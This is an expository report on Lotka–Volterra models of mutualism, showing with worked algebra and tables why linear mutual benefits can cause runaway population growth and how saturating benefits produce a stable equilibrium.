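# Why Lotka–Volterra Mutualism Is Unstable and How Saturating Benefits Stabilize It

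## Population growth, self-limitation and mutual benefit

Mutualism is an interaction between two species that benefits both. Bees drink nectar and carry pollen between flowers. Ants guard aphids against predators and feed on the sugary honeydew the aphids excrete. Nearly every species on Earth takes part in at least one mutualism, according to *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021), a review of some ninety years of mathematical models. About a third of crop production depends on animal pollinators.

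Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to describe how species change each other's numbers. The equations are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on the predator–prey case in the 1920s. For mutualists, the equations can predict that both populations grow without bound, which the ecologist Robert May called "an orgy of mutual benefaction". This prediction can be derived with school algebra, starting with one population on its own.

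### One population

Let N be a population's density: the number of individuals in a fixed area, or any other measure of its size. Write dN/dt for the speed at which N changes. If births exceed deaths by the same margin per individual however crowded the place becomes, then

dN/dt = rN

where r is births minus deaths, per individual and per unit of time. This is exponential growth. With r = 1 per year, ten individuals become 27 after one year and about 220,000 after ten.

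No population keeps that up. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed a correction in 1838, as a way out of the endless growth that Thomas Malthus had made famous, and the American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the early twentieth century (Gabriel, Saucy and Bersier (2005) tell the history briefly). The correction subtracts a term that grows with crowding:

dN/dt = N(r − aN)

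This is the logistic equation. The bracket is the per-capita growth rate, which is the growth of the whole population divided by its density. When N is tiny, the bracket is almost r, so r is the per-capita growth rate when the population is rare. The number a measures self-limitation. Each additional individual lowers everyone's growth rate by a, because it eats food, takes a nest site or passes on disease. Here is the arithmetic for r = 1 and a = 0.01.

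| Density N | Per-capita growth rate, 1 − 0.01N | Growth of the whole population, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | −0.5 | −75 |

Growth stops when r − aN = 0, which gives N = r/a = 1/0.01 = 100. Ecologists call this density the carrying capacity, K. The population grows towards K from below and shrinks towards it from above.

Both r and a can be understood in terms of births and deaths. Marshall, Cameron and Loreau (2023), in *Relationships between intrinsic population growth rate, carrying capacity and metabolism*, give the example of a microbe with r = 3. Each additional cell lowers the rate of cell division by 0.05 and raises the death rate by 0.01, so a = 0.06. Ten cells therefore lower the per-capita growth rate from 3 to 2.4, and K is 3/0.06 = 50.

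Most textbooks write the logistic equation as dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives the same curve as Verhulst's version. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, traces the popularity of this form to a historical accident (Pearl's 1930 textbook, and the Russian ecologist Georgii Gause, who copied its fitting method) and argues that it has misled people ever since. It makes K look like a fixed property of the environment, whereas in Verhulst's version K results from a balance between r and a. Marshall and colleagues conclude that anything that raises r without changing a must raise K in the same proportion.

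Suppose a mutualist partner adds 0.5 to the per-capita growth rate of the population in the table. The population then stops growing at 1.5/0.01 = 150 instead of 100, although its food and space have not changed. Some writers would say that the partner has raised the carrying capacity. Hale and Valdovinos reserve that term for the density a population reaches without its partner, and K has that meaning in the rest of this report.

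The logistic equation is a rough model that ignores sex and age and assumes that growth responds instantly to crowding. Mallet concedes that populations rarely follow it, except approximately in some single-celled organisms. Pearl used it to forecast that the population of the United States would level off at 197 million, a figure the country passed decades ago. The equation also assumes that a population grows fastest per head when it is rarest, which is false for animals that struggle to find mates or defend themselves in small numbers. It can be defended on the grounds that a straight line is the simplest useful approximation to the true relationship between growth per head and density, and a decent one near the equilibrium. But a straight-line approximation can go badly wrong far from the densities at which it was checked, and this is the problem with the Lotka–Volterra model of mutualism.

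### Adding a partner

Take two populations, with densities N1 and N2, and let each add to the other's per-capita growth rate in proportion to its own numbers:

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − a1N1 + b1N2)

dN2/dt = N2(r2 − a2N2 + b2N1)

Only the last term in each bracket is new. The benefit coefficient b1 is the amount by which one individual of species 2 raises the per-capita growth rate of species 1, and b2 is the corresponding effect of species 1 on species 2. The two need not be equal. If b1 = 0.005, a hundred partners add 0.5 to the per-capita growth rate of species 1, as in the example above.

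The signs of the two coefficients determine the kind of interaction. If both are negative, each species slows the other's growth and the equations describe competition. If one is positive and the other negative, they describe a predator and its prey. Gause and the mathematician Witt derived the mutualism model in 1935 by making the interaction coefficients in the existing competition equations positive. Boucher, James and Keeler noted in *The Ecology of Mutualism* (1982) that most later population models of mutualism began with the same change of sign.

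"Benefit" thus has a narrow meaning in the Lotka–Volterra equations, where it refers to a change in the growth rate of species 1 as N2 changes. Boucher and colleagues distinguish this population definition from an individual one, which compares the fitness of individuals that take part in the interaction with the fitness of those that do not. Biologists have long used both, but the two can give different answers. For example, many fruit-eating animals destroy some of the seeds they swallow and disperse others. This harms some seeds and helps others, and the plant population may end up larger or smaller. The population definition is also harder to verify. In 1982 Boucher and colleagues complained that few studies had shown a gain in fitness or population growth for both partners, and that most had simply described what the partners exchange.

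Notation differs between sources. The textbook chapter *Mutualisms* places r outside the bracket, as dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − α11N1 + α12N2). For positive r this is the same model with rescaled parameters (a1 = r1α11 and b1 = r1α12). For negative r it is a different model, because multiplying out the bracket makes the partner's contribution negative and the crowding term positive, so the partner does harm and crowding helps. When r is a separate term inside the bracket, a population can have a negative growth rate of its own and still gain from its partner, as some real species do.

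### Reading the two equations as a picture

In this example, both species have r = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.005. Their phase plane is a graph with N1 on the horizontal axis and N2 on the vertical axis. Each point is a pair of densities, and the two equations determine an arrow at that point showing how the densities will change next.

The useful thing to draw on it is the set of points where one species stands still. Species 1 neither grows nor shrinks when its bracket equals zero, which happens when

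N1 = (r1 + b1N2)/a1 = 100 + 0.5N2

This is the zero-growth line of species 1. It starts on the bottom edge at N1 = 100, the carrying capacity, and climbs steeply to the right. Species 1 has zero growth at 150 with 100 partners and at 200 with 200 partners. It grows to the left of the line, where its population is below the zero-growth level, and shrinks to the right. The line for species 2 is the mirror image, N2 = 100 + 0.5N1, which starts on the left edge at 100 and rises gently. Species 2 grows below its line and shrinks above it.

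The lines cross at N1 = N2 = 200. There both species stand still at once, and such a point is an equilibrium. Each species is twice as dense as it would be alone. (With b = −0.005, which is competition, the lines slope the other way and cross at about 67 each.)

An equilibrium need not be a place where populations actually end up. The bottom left corner of the square, with no individuals of either species, is an equilibrium too, since nothing comes from nothing. But release a few individuals there and both populations grow away from it. A stable equilibrium is one to which the populations return after a small disturbance. The crossing at 200 passes this test. Suppose a harsh winter reduces species 1 to 180 and spares species 2. The bracket for species 1 is now 1 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.2, so it grows. The bracket for species 2 is 1 − 2 + 0.9 = −0.1, so it declines a little, because it has lost some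 of its help. Could the two drag each other down from there? Call the distances from equilibrium x = N1 − 200 and y = N2 − 200. For small distances the equations reduce to

dx/dt = −2x + y and dy/dt = x − 2y

Adding them shows that the sum x + y shrinks at rate 1, and subtracting them shows that the difference x − y shrinks at rate 3. Since both decay to zero, so do x and y, and the pair returns to 200 and 200. *Impossible ecologies* (Meng, Horvát and colleagues, 2023) applies the general form of this test to every possible pattern of Lotka–Volterra interactions among up to five species. It also requires the equilibrium to be feasible, meaning that no density is negative. Two straight lines nearly always cross somewhere, but the crossing can be at an impossible density, such as −40 animals.

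### Facultative and obligate partners

So far, both species could live alone. Biologists call a species a facultative mutualist if it does better with its partner but can persist without it. The aphids are the standard example, and the ecologist John Addicott's model, based on aphids and their ants, gives both partners a positive density when alone. In the equations, a facultative species has r greater than zero.

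An obligate mutualist cannot persist without its partner. The senita moth of the Sonoran Desert pollinates the senita cactus and lays its eggs in the flowers, and its larvae feed on the developing seeds. Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, describe the moth's whole life cycle as tied to the cactus. Without the cactus, moth deaths exceed births, so the moth's r is negative.

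With r = −0.2 and a and b as before, an obligate species always declines when alone. Its per-capita rate of decline is highest when it is crowded and eases towards 0.2 a year as it becomes rare. The bracket in its growth equation is −0.2 − 0.01N1 + 0.005N2, which can be positive only if there are more than 0.2/0.005 = 40 partners. Its zero-growth line therefore starts on the left-hand edge of the square at N2 = 40, whereas a facultative species' line starts on the bottom edge. The formula K = r/a gives −20, which cannot be a population size, but Hale and Valdovinos interpret a negative K as a measure of the deficit that the partner's help must overcome before the population can persist.

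Whether it persists depends on its partner. With a facultative partner whose r is 1, this obligate species settles at 40 and its partner at 120. If the partner is also obligate, with the same r of −0.2, the two lines cross at −40 for each species, the infeasible crossing just mentioned, and both species die out.

### The shape of the benefit

The term b1N2 assumes a linear functional response. Ecologists use that name for the curve that relates one population's rate of change to the density of another. They first applied it to predators, plotting how many prey each one eats as prey become more common. For mutualists, the curve plots benefit received against partner density. Because it is a straight line in the equations above, the ten-thousandth partner adds exactly as much as the first. With b = 0.005, ten thousand partners would add 50 to a per-capita growth rate that is 1 when the species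 is alone.

Few services seem to work like that. A plant has only so many flowers, and once pollinators have visited most of them, another bee adds little benefit. Holland and colleagues make this point and suspect that saturating benefits, which level off as partners become more numerous, are the most common kind in nature, though this is their judgement rather than a count of cases. A common formula for a saturating benefit is bN/(1 + hN), where N is the partner's density and the saturation constant h sets how soon the benefit approaches its ceiling of b/h. When partners are rare, hN is close to zero and the formula is nearly equal to the linear benefit bN. The linear model therefore describes a young or sparse mutualism reasonably well, but becomes doubtful as the populations grow.

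Holland and colleagues also point out that b is a net figure, the benefit a species gets from its partner minus what it loses by the interaction. Making nectar uses sugar, and the senita moth's larvae eat some of the cactus's seeds. When ants are scarce, aphids may lose more by producing honeydew than they gain from protection. In that case the effect of the ants changes sign as their numbers rise, which a constant b cannot represent.

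The linear equations represent a feedback loop in which more of species 1 makes species 2 grow faster, and more of species 2 makes species 1 grow faster. Self-limitation counteracts this loop. In the worked example it was strong enough to halt both species at 200, but that result depended on the numbers chosen. Modellers who want to rule out unlimited growth sometimes impose a ceiling. *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* starts from the same pair of equations and multiplies each species' growth by a factor that falls to zero as its density approaches a maximum, set at 1,000 in the simulations. This keeps the populations finite but does not identify what limits them in nature.

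## Why linear mutual benefit leads to runaway growth

In the worked example, both populations stopped growing at 200 because self-limitation outweighed the benefit each species got from the other. Solving the two equations for any r, a and b shows how much self-limitation two mutualists need to avoid runaway growth.

### Where the zero-growth lines cross

Neither population changes when both brackets equal zero:

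r1 − a1N1 + b1N2 = 0

r2 − a2N2 + b2N1 = 0

The condition for species 2 rearranges to N2 = (r2 + b2N1)/a2. Substituting this into the condition for species 1, multiplying by a2 and collecting the terms in N1 gives

N1(a1a2 − b1b2) = r1a2 + r2b1

Dividing by the bracket gives the equilibrium density of species 1, marked with a star. Swapping the labels gives that of species 2:

N1* = (r1a2 + r2b1)/(a1a2 − b1b2)

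N2* = (r2a1 + r1b2)/(a1a2 − b1b2)

Facultative partners have positive r, so both numerators are positive. The two formulas share a denominator, and its sign decides whether the densities are possible ones. Facultative partners therefore have a joint equilibrium only if

b1b2 < a1a2

To prevent runaway growth, the product of the two benefit coefficients, b1b2, has to be smaller than the product of the two self-limitation coefficients, a1a2. In *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism*, Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006) call a mutualism weak if it meets this condition and strong if b1b2 is greater than a1a2.

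The same condition appears in the phase plane, where the zero-growth line of species 1 has slope a1/b1 and that of species 2 has slope b2/a2. The lines meet at positive densities only if the line of species 1 is steeper, which requires a1a2 > b1b2. Raising either benefit coefficient brings the slopes closer together and moves the crossing to higher densities. When b1b2 equals a1a2, the lines are parallel and the equilibrium has, as Graves and colleagues put it, "gone off to infinity". When b1b2 exceeds a1a2, the lines cross at negative densities.

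The condition does not depend on r1 or r2, so two facultative species with tiny growth rates that meet it also grow without bound, though this happens later than it does for fast-growing species.

The condition also restricts the product of the two benefit coefficients, not each coefficient separately. Suppose both species have r = 1 and a = 0.01, and species 1 gains a lot from its partner (b1 = 0.03) but gives little back (b2 = 0.002). The benefit to species 1 is three times its self-limitation, yet the product is 0.00006, below the limit of 0.0001, and the populations settle at 1,000 and 300. The textbook chapter *Mutualisms* attributes infinite populations to a benefit larger than the species' effect on itself, which is exact only when the partners are alike. An exercise in the same chapter fixes self-limitation at 0.1 for both species and varies each benefit coefficient from 0 to 0.2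 in steps of 0.02, which makes 121 combinations. The product condition holds and the populations settle in 73 of them, but both benefits are below 0.1 in only 25 of those 73.

### The help that comes back

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for N1* by a1a2 makes it easier to interpret. With K1 = r1/a1 and K2 = r2/a2,

N1* = (K1 + (b1/a1)K2)/(1 − q), where q = b1b2/(a1a2)

The numerator is the density species 1 would reach if its partner stayed at its own carrying capacity. With b = 0.005 for both species, that is 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. But those 150 individuals raise species 2 by 75 above its carrying capacity, and the extra 75 raise species 1 by another 37.5. Each round adds a fraction q of what the previous round added, here a quarter, so species 1 goes from 150 to 187.5 to 196.9 and approaches 200. The factor 1/(1 − q) is the sum 1 + q + q² + q³ + … over all these rounds, which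 here is 4/3.

If q is 1, every round adds as much as the one before. If q is greater than 1, every round adds more, and the total has no limit. (The rounds are a way of doing the sum. In the model both populations grow at the same time.) For two identical species with r = 1 and a = 0.01 the equilibrium formula shrinks to N* = 1/(0.01 − b):

| Benefit coefficient b | Share returned per round, q | Equilibrium density of each species |
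|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 0.009 | 0.81 | 1,000 |
| 0.0099 | 0.98 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | none |
| 0.012 | 1.44 | none (the formula gives −500) |

Near the threshold, the densities are very sensitive to b. Raising b by a tenth, from 0.009 to 0.0099, multiplies both populations by ten. Estimating b to within ten per cent would be good accuracy for field work, but it would still leave an ecologist with almost no idea what density to expect.

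### Whether the equilibrium holds

The stability check at 200 used the equations for small distances from equilibrium. The general version collects the coefficients of those equations in a table called the Jacobian matrix. Each entry is the response of one population's growth to a small change in one density:

| | Change in N1 | Change in N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of species 1 | −a1N1* | b1N1* |
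| Growth of species 2 | b2N2* | −a2N2* |

Two numbers computed from this matrix settle the question. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is −(a1N1* + a2N2*), and it is negative at any equilibrium with both species present. The determinant, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, is

N1*N2*(a1a2 − b1b2)

The matrix has two eigenvalues, the rates at which the two independent parts of a small disturbance grow (if positive) or fade (if negative). They add up to the trace and multiply to the determinant. If b1b2 is below a1a2, the determinant is positive and both eigenvalues are negative, so every small disturbance fades. If b1b2 is above a1a2, one eigenvalue is positive and the equilibrium is unstable. For facultative partners, b1b2 being below a1a2 therefore guarantees both that an equilibrium exists and that it is stable.

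With b = 0.005 the eigenvalues are −1 and −3, as before, and with b = 0.009 they are −1 and −19. The slow rate, which governs recovery when both species lose numbers together, stays at −1 however close b comes to 0.01. (With unequal growth rates, it lies between −r1 and −r2.) A pair of mutualists close to runaway growth therefore recovers from a bad winter about as quickly as a pair far from it, so an observer watching for slow recovery would get no warning.

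The Jacobian covers only small disturbances. The mathematician B. S. Goh proved in 1979 that in this model of mutualism local stability implies global stability, meaning that the populations reach the equilibrium from any starting densities above zero. For two species the proof is short. Let x = N1 − N1* and y = N2 − N2*. The brackets are zero at equilibrium, so at any distance from it they equal exactly −a1x + b1y and −a2y + b2x. Now take the quantity

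V = b2(N1 − N1* − N1* ln(N1/N1*)) + b1(N2 − N2* − N2* ln(N2/N2*))

V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. Its rate of change works out as

dV/dt = −a1b2x² + 2b1b2xy − a2b1y²

This expression is negative unless x and y are both zero exactly when a1a2 is greater than b1b2. V then falls until the populations reach the equilibrium. In the example with b = 0.005, dV/dt is −0.00005(x² − xy + y²), and the expression in parentheses is never negative. Even if species 1 starts with five individuals and species 2 with ten thousand, both populations end up at 200.

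### Past the threshold

What happens when b1b2 is too large? The symmetric case has an exact answer. Let both species start at the same density, so that N1 = N2 = N at all times. The two equations become one:

dN/dt = N(1 + (b − 0.01)N)

At b = 0.01 the density term vanishes because each partner's help exactly cancels the other's crowding. This leaves dN/dt = N, which is exponential growth. An unequal start changes little. Adding the two brackets still cancels the densities and leaves 2, so the product N1N2 grows exponentially at rate 2.

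At b = 0.012 the equation is dN/dt = N(1 + 0.002N), and the per-capita growth rate now rises as the population grows. Separating the variables and integrating gives

N/(1 + 0.002N) = Ceᵗ

where C is a constant that depends on the starting density. With 100 of each species at the start, C = 100/1.2 = 83.3. Solving for N,

N = 83.3eᵗ/(1 − eᵗ/6)

The denominator reaches zero when eᵗ = 6. At t = ln 6, about 1.8 years, the density is infinite.

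| Years | b = 0.009 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 232 | 272 | 414 |
| 1.5 | 332 | 448 | 1,476 |
| 1.7 | 378 | 547 | 5,203 |
| 1.79 | 400 | 599 | about 284,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 million | no value |

Mathematicians call this blow-up in finite time. An exponentially growing population is finite on every date, but here the populations become infinite before the end of the second year, and the solution does not exist beyond that point. Starting with fewer individuals only delays the blow-up, which takes about 6.2 years with one individual of each species. Slower growth doesn't help much either. With r cut from 1 to 0.1 and starting populations of 100, the blow-up comes after about four years.

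Close to the blow-up time T, self-limitation and the original growth rate hardly matter, and dN/dt is roughly 0.002N². The density then grows like 1/(T − t), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. *Blowup Estimates for a Mutualistic Model in Ecology* proves upper and lower bounds of this form for two mutualists that also spread along a line, so movement does not prevent the blow-up. For facultative partners with unequal coefficients, Graves and colleagues find that every start with both species present leads to unbounded growth once b1b2 exceeds a1a2.

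### From 1935 to the 1970s

The threshold has been known since the model was introduced. In *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection*, Gause and Witt (1935) wrote equations for "mutual aid" between a host and its symbiont. According to Hale and Valdovinos, they noticed that stronger mutual aid raises both equilibrium densities until they go to infinity. They thought this unreasonable and pointed to laboratory studies suggesting that the interaction should weaken as the populations grow, which is roughly the modern explanation.

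Almost nobody followed up Gause and Witt's work on mutualism for nearly forty years. They had drawn on the work of Vladimir Kostitzin, a veteran of the Russian revolutions of 1905 and 1917 who ran the Soviet Union's Geophysics Institute before moving to France and collaborating with Volterra. Boucher and colleagues say that ecologists almost totally ignored Kostitzin's theory of mutualism while the mathematics of competition and predation flourished. They suggest, as a hypothesis for historians to test, that the reason was political. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin had made mutualism famous in 1902 with *Mutual Aid*, a best-selling reply to the Social Darwinists, and several of the biologists who cared about the subject had left-wing sympathies. Theorists may also have preferred competition and predation because those models gave them exclusion and cycles to study, whereas the mutualism equations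 produced unbounded growth.

Mathematical interest in mutualism returned in the 1970s. May argued that mutualism tends to destabilize communities of many species, and modellers worked out in detail when the two-species equations predict runaway growth. John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher made the most useful addition in 1978. Gause and Witt's version covered only facultative partners, but Vandermeer and Boucher treated dependence on a partner as a continuum, with r running from positive to negative, and examined what the linear model predicts for species that cannot live alone.

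### Partners that cannot live alone

Take two obligate mutualists, with r1 and r2 both negative. Species 1 grows only if it has enough partners to cover both its built-in deficit and its own crowding, and the same goes for species 2:

b1N2 > |r1| + a1N1 and b2N1 > |r2| + a2N2

For both populations to grow at once, both inequalities must hold. They still hold if the deficits are dropped, and multiplying them together then gives b1b2N1N2 > a1a2N1N2. Two obligate partners can therefore grow at once only if b1b2 is greater than a1a2. If it is smaller, both populations die out from any starting densities, however high.

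If b1b2 is greater than a1a2, a positive equilibrium exists, since the numerators and the denominator in the formulas are now all negative. But the determinant of the Jacobian is negative too, so the equilibrium is unstable and lies on a threshold between extinction and runaway growth. For example, if r = −0.2, a = 0.01 and b = 0.012 for both species, the equilibrium is at 100 each. Both species die out if they start at 90 each, but if they start at 110 each, they grow slowly at first and then explode after about twelve years. A surplus of one species can make up for a shortage of the other, roughly one for one near the threshold, so starting populations of 95 and 110 would also explode.

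In the linear model, two obligate partners therefore either go extinct or grow without bound, and no choice of coefficients gives them a stable equilibrium at which both persist. This happens because self-limitation and benefit both increase in proportion to density. A benefit strong enough to overcome the partners' negative intrinsic growth rates at moderate densities stays just as strong per partner at high densities, so self-limitation cannot stop their growth.

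Mixed pairs turn on one further comparison. Let species 1 be facultative and species 2 obligate. A few individuals of species 2 that arrive among a settled population of species 1 receive help worth b2K1 each, and they increase only if this exceeds their deficit |r2|. Graves and colleagues work through every combination, and match them to the eight cases that Vandermeer and Boucher had listed:

| Partners | b1b2 below a1a2 | b1b2 above a1a2 |
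|---|---|---|
| Both facultative | Stable coexistence from any start | Runaway growth from any start |
| One obligate, and b2K1 exceeds its deficit | Stable coexistence from any start | Runaway growth from any start |
| One obligate, and b2K1 falls short of its deficit | The obligate species dies out and its partner settles at K1 | Above a threshold, runaway growth; below it, the obligate species dies out |
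| Both obligate | Both die out | Above a threshold, runaway growth; below it, both die out |

The pair from the previous section that settled at 40 and 120 belongs in the second row. Help from 100 partners raised the obligate species' growth rate by 0.5 a year, which exceeded its deficit of 0.2. With a deficit of 0.6, it would have gone extinct.

No cell of the table contains both a threshold and a stable equilibrium. Graves and colleagues consider this a drawback of the model because they expected real mutualists to show both, with populations that collapse if they fall too low and otherwise settle down.

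### Was May right to dismiss the model?

In 1976, May called the Lotka–Volterra models "inadequate for even a first discussion of mutualism" because they tend to produce "silly solutions" in which both species undergo "unbounded exponential growth, in an orgy of mutual benefaction". He added that a minimally realistic model must allow for "saturation in the magnitude of at least one of the reciprocal benefits".

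May's word "exponential" is exact only at the threshold, where b1b2 equals a1a2. Above it, growth is faster than exponential and densities become infinite in finite time, so if anything May understated the problem. He did write that the models "tend to" produce silly solutions, though, and the weak cases in the table have none. When b1b2 is below a1a2, facultative partners approach a single equilibrium from any positive starting densities, and each is denser there than it would be alone. The model is therefore a reasonable start for a first discussion of mutualisms like that of aphids and ants.

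Two arguments go further and defend the runaway cases as well. *Mutualisms* likens them to exponential growth, a potentially useful idea that needs some moderation before it can describe the long run. Ecologists teach dN/dt = rN in the first week of a course, despite its endless growth, as a description of a population with room to spare. The linear mutualism model could be taken in the same spirit, and there is some mathematical support for this. Graves and colleagues expand their own model, in which benefits level off, for low densities and small growth rates, and recover the Lotka–Volterra equations. However, exponential growth leaves out self-limitation, which is the obvious thing to add, whereas the mutualism equations already include it and run away regardless, so they need some other correction.

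According to Hale and Valdovinos, Vandermeer and Boucher defended unbounded growth as an informative result because it means that both species persist. They thought it more useful to ask whether species persist than whether they return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Boucher and colleagues were blunter in 1982, calling the usual stability criteria "probably irrelevant to existence in the real world". This is fair as far as extinction goes, since a runaway pair in the linear model is not dying out. But "persisting indefinitely", their phrase for such cases, cannot be literally true of a solution that ceases to exist after 1.8 years.

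Mao, Marion and Renshaw prove in *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics* that adding even a tiny amount of random environmental variation to a general class of population equations can prevent a finite-time explosion with probability one. The blow-up date therefore depends on perfectly steady conditions, and ecologists should not take it as a forecast. The result removes the objection about finite-time explosion, but it does not make a1, a2, b1 and b2 any more realistic.

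Obligate pairs are the strongest evidence for May's argument. Leaf-cutting ants grow a fungus in their nests and eat it, and Boucher and colleagues note that the fungi in many such partnerships seem incapable of living independently. Hale and Valdovinos class a model of one ant–fungus pair as obligate on both sides. These partnerships exist at finite densities, which the linear model does not allow for any parameter values, so poorly chosen parameters cannot explain its failure.

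Even when the linear model has a stable equilibrium, it can greatly overstate the benefit of mutualism. Suppose the true benefit has the saturating form bN/(1 + hN), with h = 0.0025 and b = 0.005. At the linear model's equilibrium of 200 partners, the linear term gives a benefit of 1 per year and the saturating term gives 0.67, so the linear model overstates the benefit by half. With b = 0.009, the linear equilibrium is 1,000, where the linear benefit is 3.5 times the saturating one. As a weak mutualism approaches the threshold for runaway growth, the linear model predicts higher densities, at which it is less accurate. May's verdict is too harsh for facultative partners that help each other only a little, but about right for other mutualists.

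## How saturating benefits restore a stable equilibrium

A bee can visit only so many flowers because each visit takes time. In 1989 the ecologist Wright added this limit to the mutualism equations by replacing the linear benefit bN with the saturating benefit bN/(1 + hN). With this change, two facultative partners settle at finite densities however strongly they help each other.

### The time each visit takes

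*Nestedness in complex networks* (2019), a review of the structure of networks such as those linking plants and pollinators, presents Wright's argument in terms of bees and flowers. A bee travels to a flower, collects pollen and carries it back to the cells where its larvae develop. The time this takes is the handling time, t. While searching, the bee finds flowers at a rate sN, where N is the plant density and s is the bee's search efficiency.

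Suppose the bee makes V visits in one unit of time. The visits take up tV of that time, which leaves 1 − tV for searching, so

V = sN(1 − tV)

Solving for V gives

V = sN/(1 + stN)

If each visit adds c to the bees' per-capita growth rate, the benefit is cV = bN/(1 + hN), where b = cs and h = st. Ecologists call this curve a Type II functional response. C. S. Holling had already observed it in predators, which also need time to deal with each item of food.

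The ceiling b/h equals c/t, the yield of a visit divided by the time it takes. Search efficiency cancels out, so bees that are better at finding flowers don't have a higher ceiling, though they get close to it when plants are still sparse. If visits took no time, h would be zero and the model would be linear again.

### Why growth has to stop

The proof that neither population can grow without limit takes one line:

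bN/(1 + hN) < bN/(hN) = b/h

The bracket in the equation for species 1 is therefore always smaller than r1 + b1/h1 − a1N1. This expression is negative whenever N1 is greater than (r1 + b1/h1)/a1, so the population shrinks above that density, no matter how many partners it has. This holds for any value of the product b1b2, which determined whether the linear model was stable.

Self-limitation is still necessary, because the proof divides by a1. Without it, a population with unlimited partners would grow exponentially forever at the rate r1 + b1/h1. Saturation prevents the finite-time blow-up, and self-limitation stops the remaining growth.

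Take the runaway pair again, with r = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.012, and give both species a saturation constant of h = 0.01, so that the benefit reaches half its ceiling at 100 partners. The ceiling is 0.012/0.01 = 1.2 per year, and neither species can stay above (1 + 1.2)/0.01 = 220. Since the species are identical, they settle at the same density N, which satisfies

1 − 0.01N + 0.012N/(1 + 0.01N) = 0

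Multiplying by 1 + 0.01N and simplifying gives N² − 120N − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 177. If both species start at 100, each reaches 167 after 1.79 years, compared with about 284,000 in the linear model.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

| Benefit coefficient b | Linear model | Saturating model, h = 0.01 | Upper limit in the saturating model |
|---|---|---|---|
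| 0.005 | 200 | 128 | 150 |
| 0.009 | 1,000 | 155 | 190 |
| 0.0099 | 10,000 | 161 | 199 |
| 0.012 | runaway | 177 | 220 |
| 0.12 | runaway | 1,208 | 1,300 |

With saturating benefits, both populations stay finite at b = 0.01, where the linear model breaks down. Even when b is ten times larger than in the runaway example, both level off at about 1,208. They are also no longer extremely sensitive to b near the threshold. Raising b from 0.009 to 0.0099 increases both densities by only about 4 per cent.

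### One ceiling is enough

May required only one of the two benefits to saturate, which is enough because it bounds both populations. Suppose species 1 receives a saturating benefit and species 2 a linear one. Species 1 cannot stay above its limit, which is 220 in the example. The benefit it gives species 2 therefore cannot stay above 0.012 × 220 = 2.64 per year, and species 2 cannot stay above (1 + 2.64)/0.01 = 364. The pair settles at about 192 for species 1 and 331 for species 2. Both densities are higher than the 177 that each species reaches when both benefits saturate, and species 2 gains more.

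This matters for pollination, because Wright's derivation applies to the bee and not to the plant. Plants do not search for bees. To find what a plant receives, take the visits made by one bee, sP/(1 + stP), where P is the density of plants. Multiply by the number of bees, A, and divide by the number of plants among which they share their visits. Each plant gets

sA/(1 + stP)

The plant's benefit increases linearly with the number of bees and falls as plants become more crowded, because the same bees have to serve more plants. According to the survey by Hale and Valdovinos, the ecologists Soberón and Martinez del Rio used a benefit of this kind in a detailed pollination model published in 1981. The benefit per plant has no fixed ceiling, but the benefit per bee does, which limits the number of bees and therefore the number of plants.

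Plants may also have a handling time. Revilla's *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* (2013) derives one from the rate at which a plant produces flowers or fruits. If a new flower takes time to make, a plant can use only so many visits in a season, which limits the plant population's density however many animals visit it.

### Why facultative partners have exactly one joint equilibrium

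Boundedness rules out infinite populations, but it doesn't say how many equilibria there are or whether they are stable. The shape of the zero-growth lines settles both questions. With a saturating benefit, the zero-growth line of species 1 is

N1 = (r1 + b1N2/(1 + h1N2))/a1

The zero-growth line of species 1 starts at the carrying capacity K1, as in the linear model. Each additional partner moves it to the right by less than the one before, so it bends upwards and becomes almost vertical as it approaches the upper limit of species 1. The line of species 2 likewise flattens out below its own limit. Because both lines bend towards these limits, they have to cross, unlike the straight lines in the runaway example, which drew further and further apart.

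The two species' nullclines cross only once, which can be shown using a function G(N1). When species 1 is held at density N1, species 2 has a corresponding equilibrium density. G(N1) is the equilibrium density of species 1 when species 2 is held at that level. Each crossing is a joint equilibrium, where G(N1) = N1.

For facultative partners, G(0) is positive because species 2 persists on its own and gives species 1 some help. G rises with N1, but less and less steeply, because the benefits level off in both directions, from species 1 to species 2 and back. G also never exceeds the upper limit of species 1. The curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and because it always bends downwards, it crosses the diagonal exactly once.

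The curve must also be less steep than the diagonal where it crosses. Its slope there is

(β1/a1)(β2/a2)

where β1 is the amount by which one more partner raises the growth rate of species 1 at the equilibrium, and β2 is the same for species 2. A slope below 1 means β1β2 < a1a2. This is the stability condition of the linear model with β in place of b, so the equilibrium is stable. With Wright's curve, β = b/(1 + hN)². At 177 partners it comes to 0.0016, about an eighth of the value of 0.012 that applies when partners are rare, and the two eigenvalues are about −1.5 and −2.0.

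The populations also approach this equilibrium from far away, as the same numbers show. Eventually neither species exceeds 220. With at most 220 partners, a species cannot stay above 182.5, and repeating the calculation lowers this upper bound to 177.5 and then 176.8. Each species also reaches at least 100 unaided. With at least 100 partners, it reaches at least 160, and repeating the calculation raises this lower bound to 173.8 and then 176.2. Both bounds converge to about 176.6, so both populations do too. Dean's *A simple model of mutualism* (1983) reached the same general conclusion some years before Wright, that two facultative partners arrive at a stable equilibrium whatever their starting densities.

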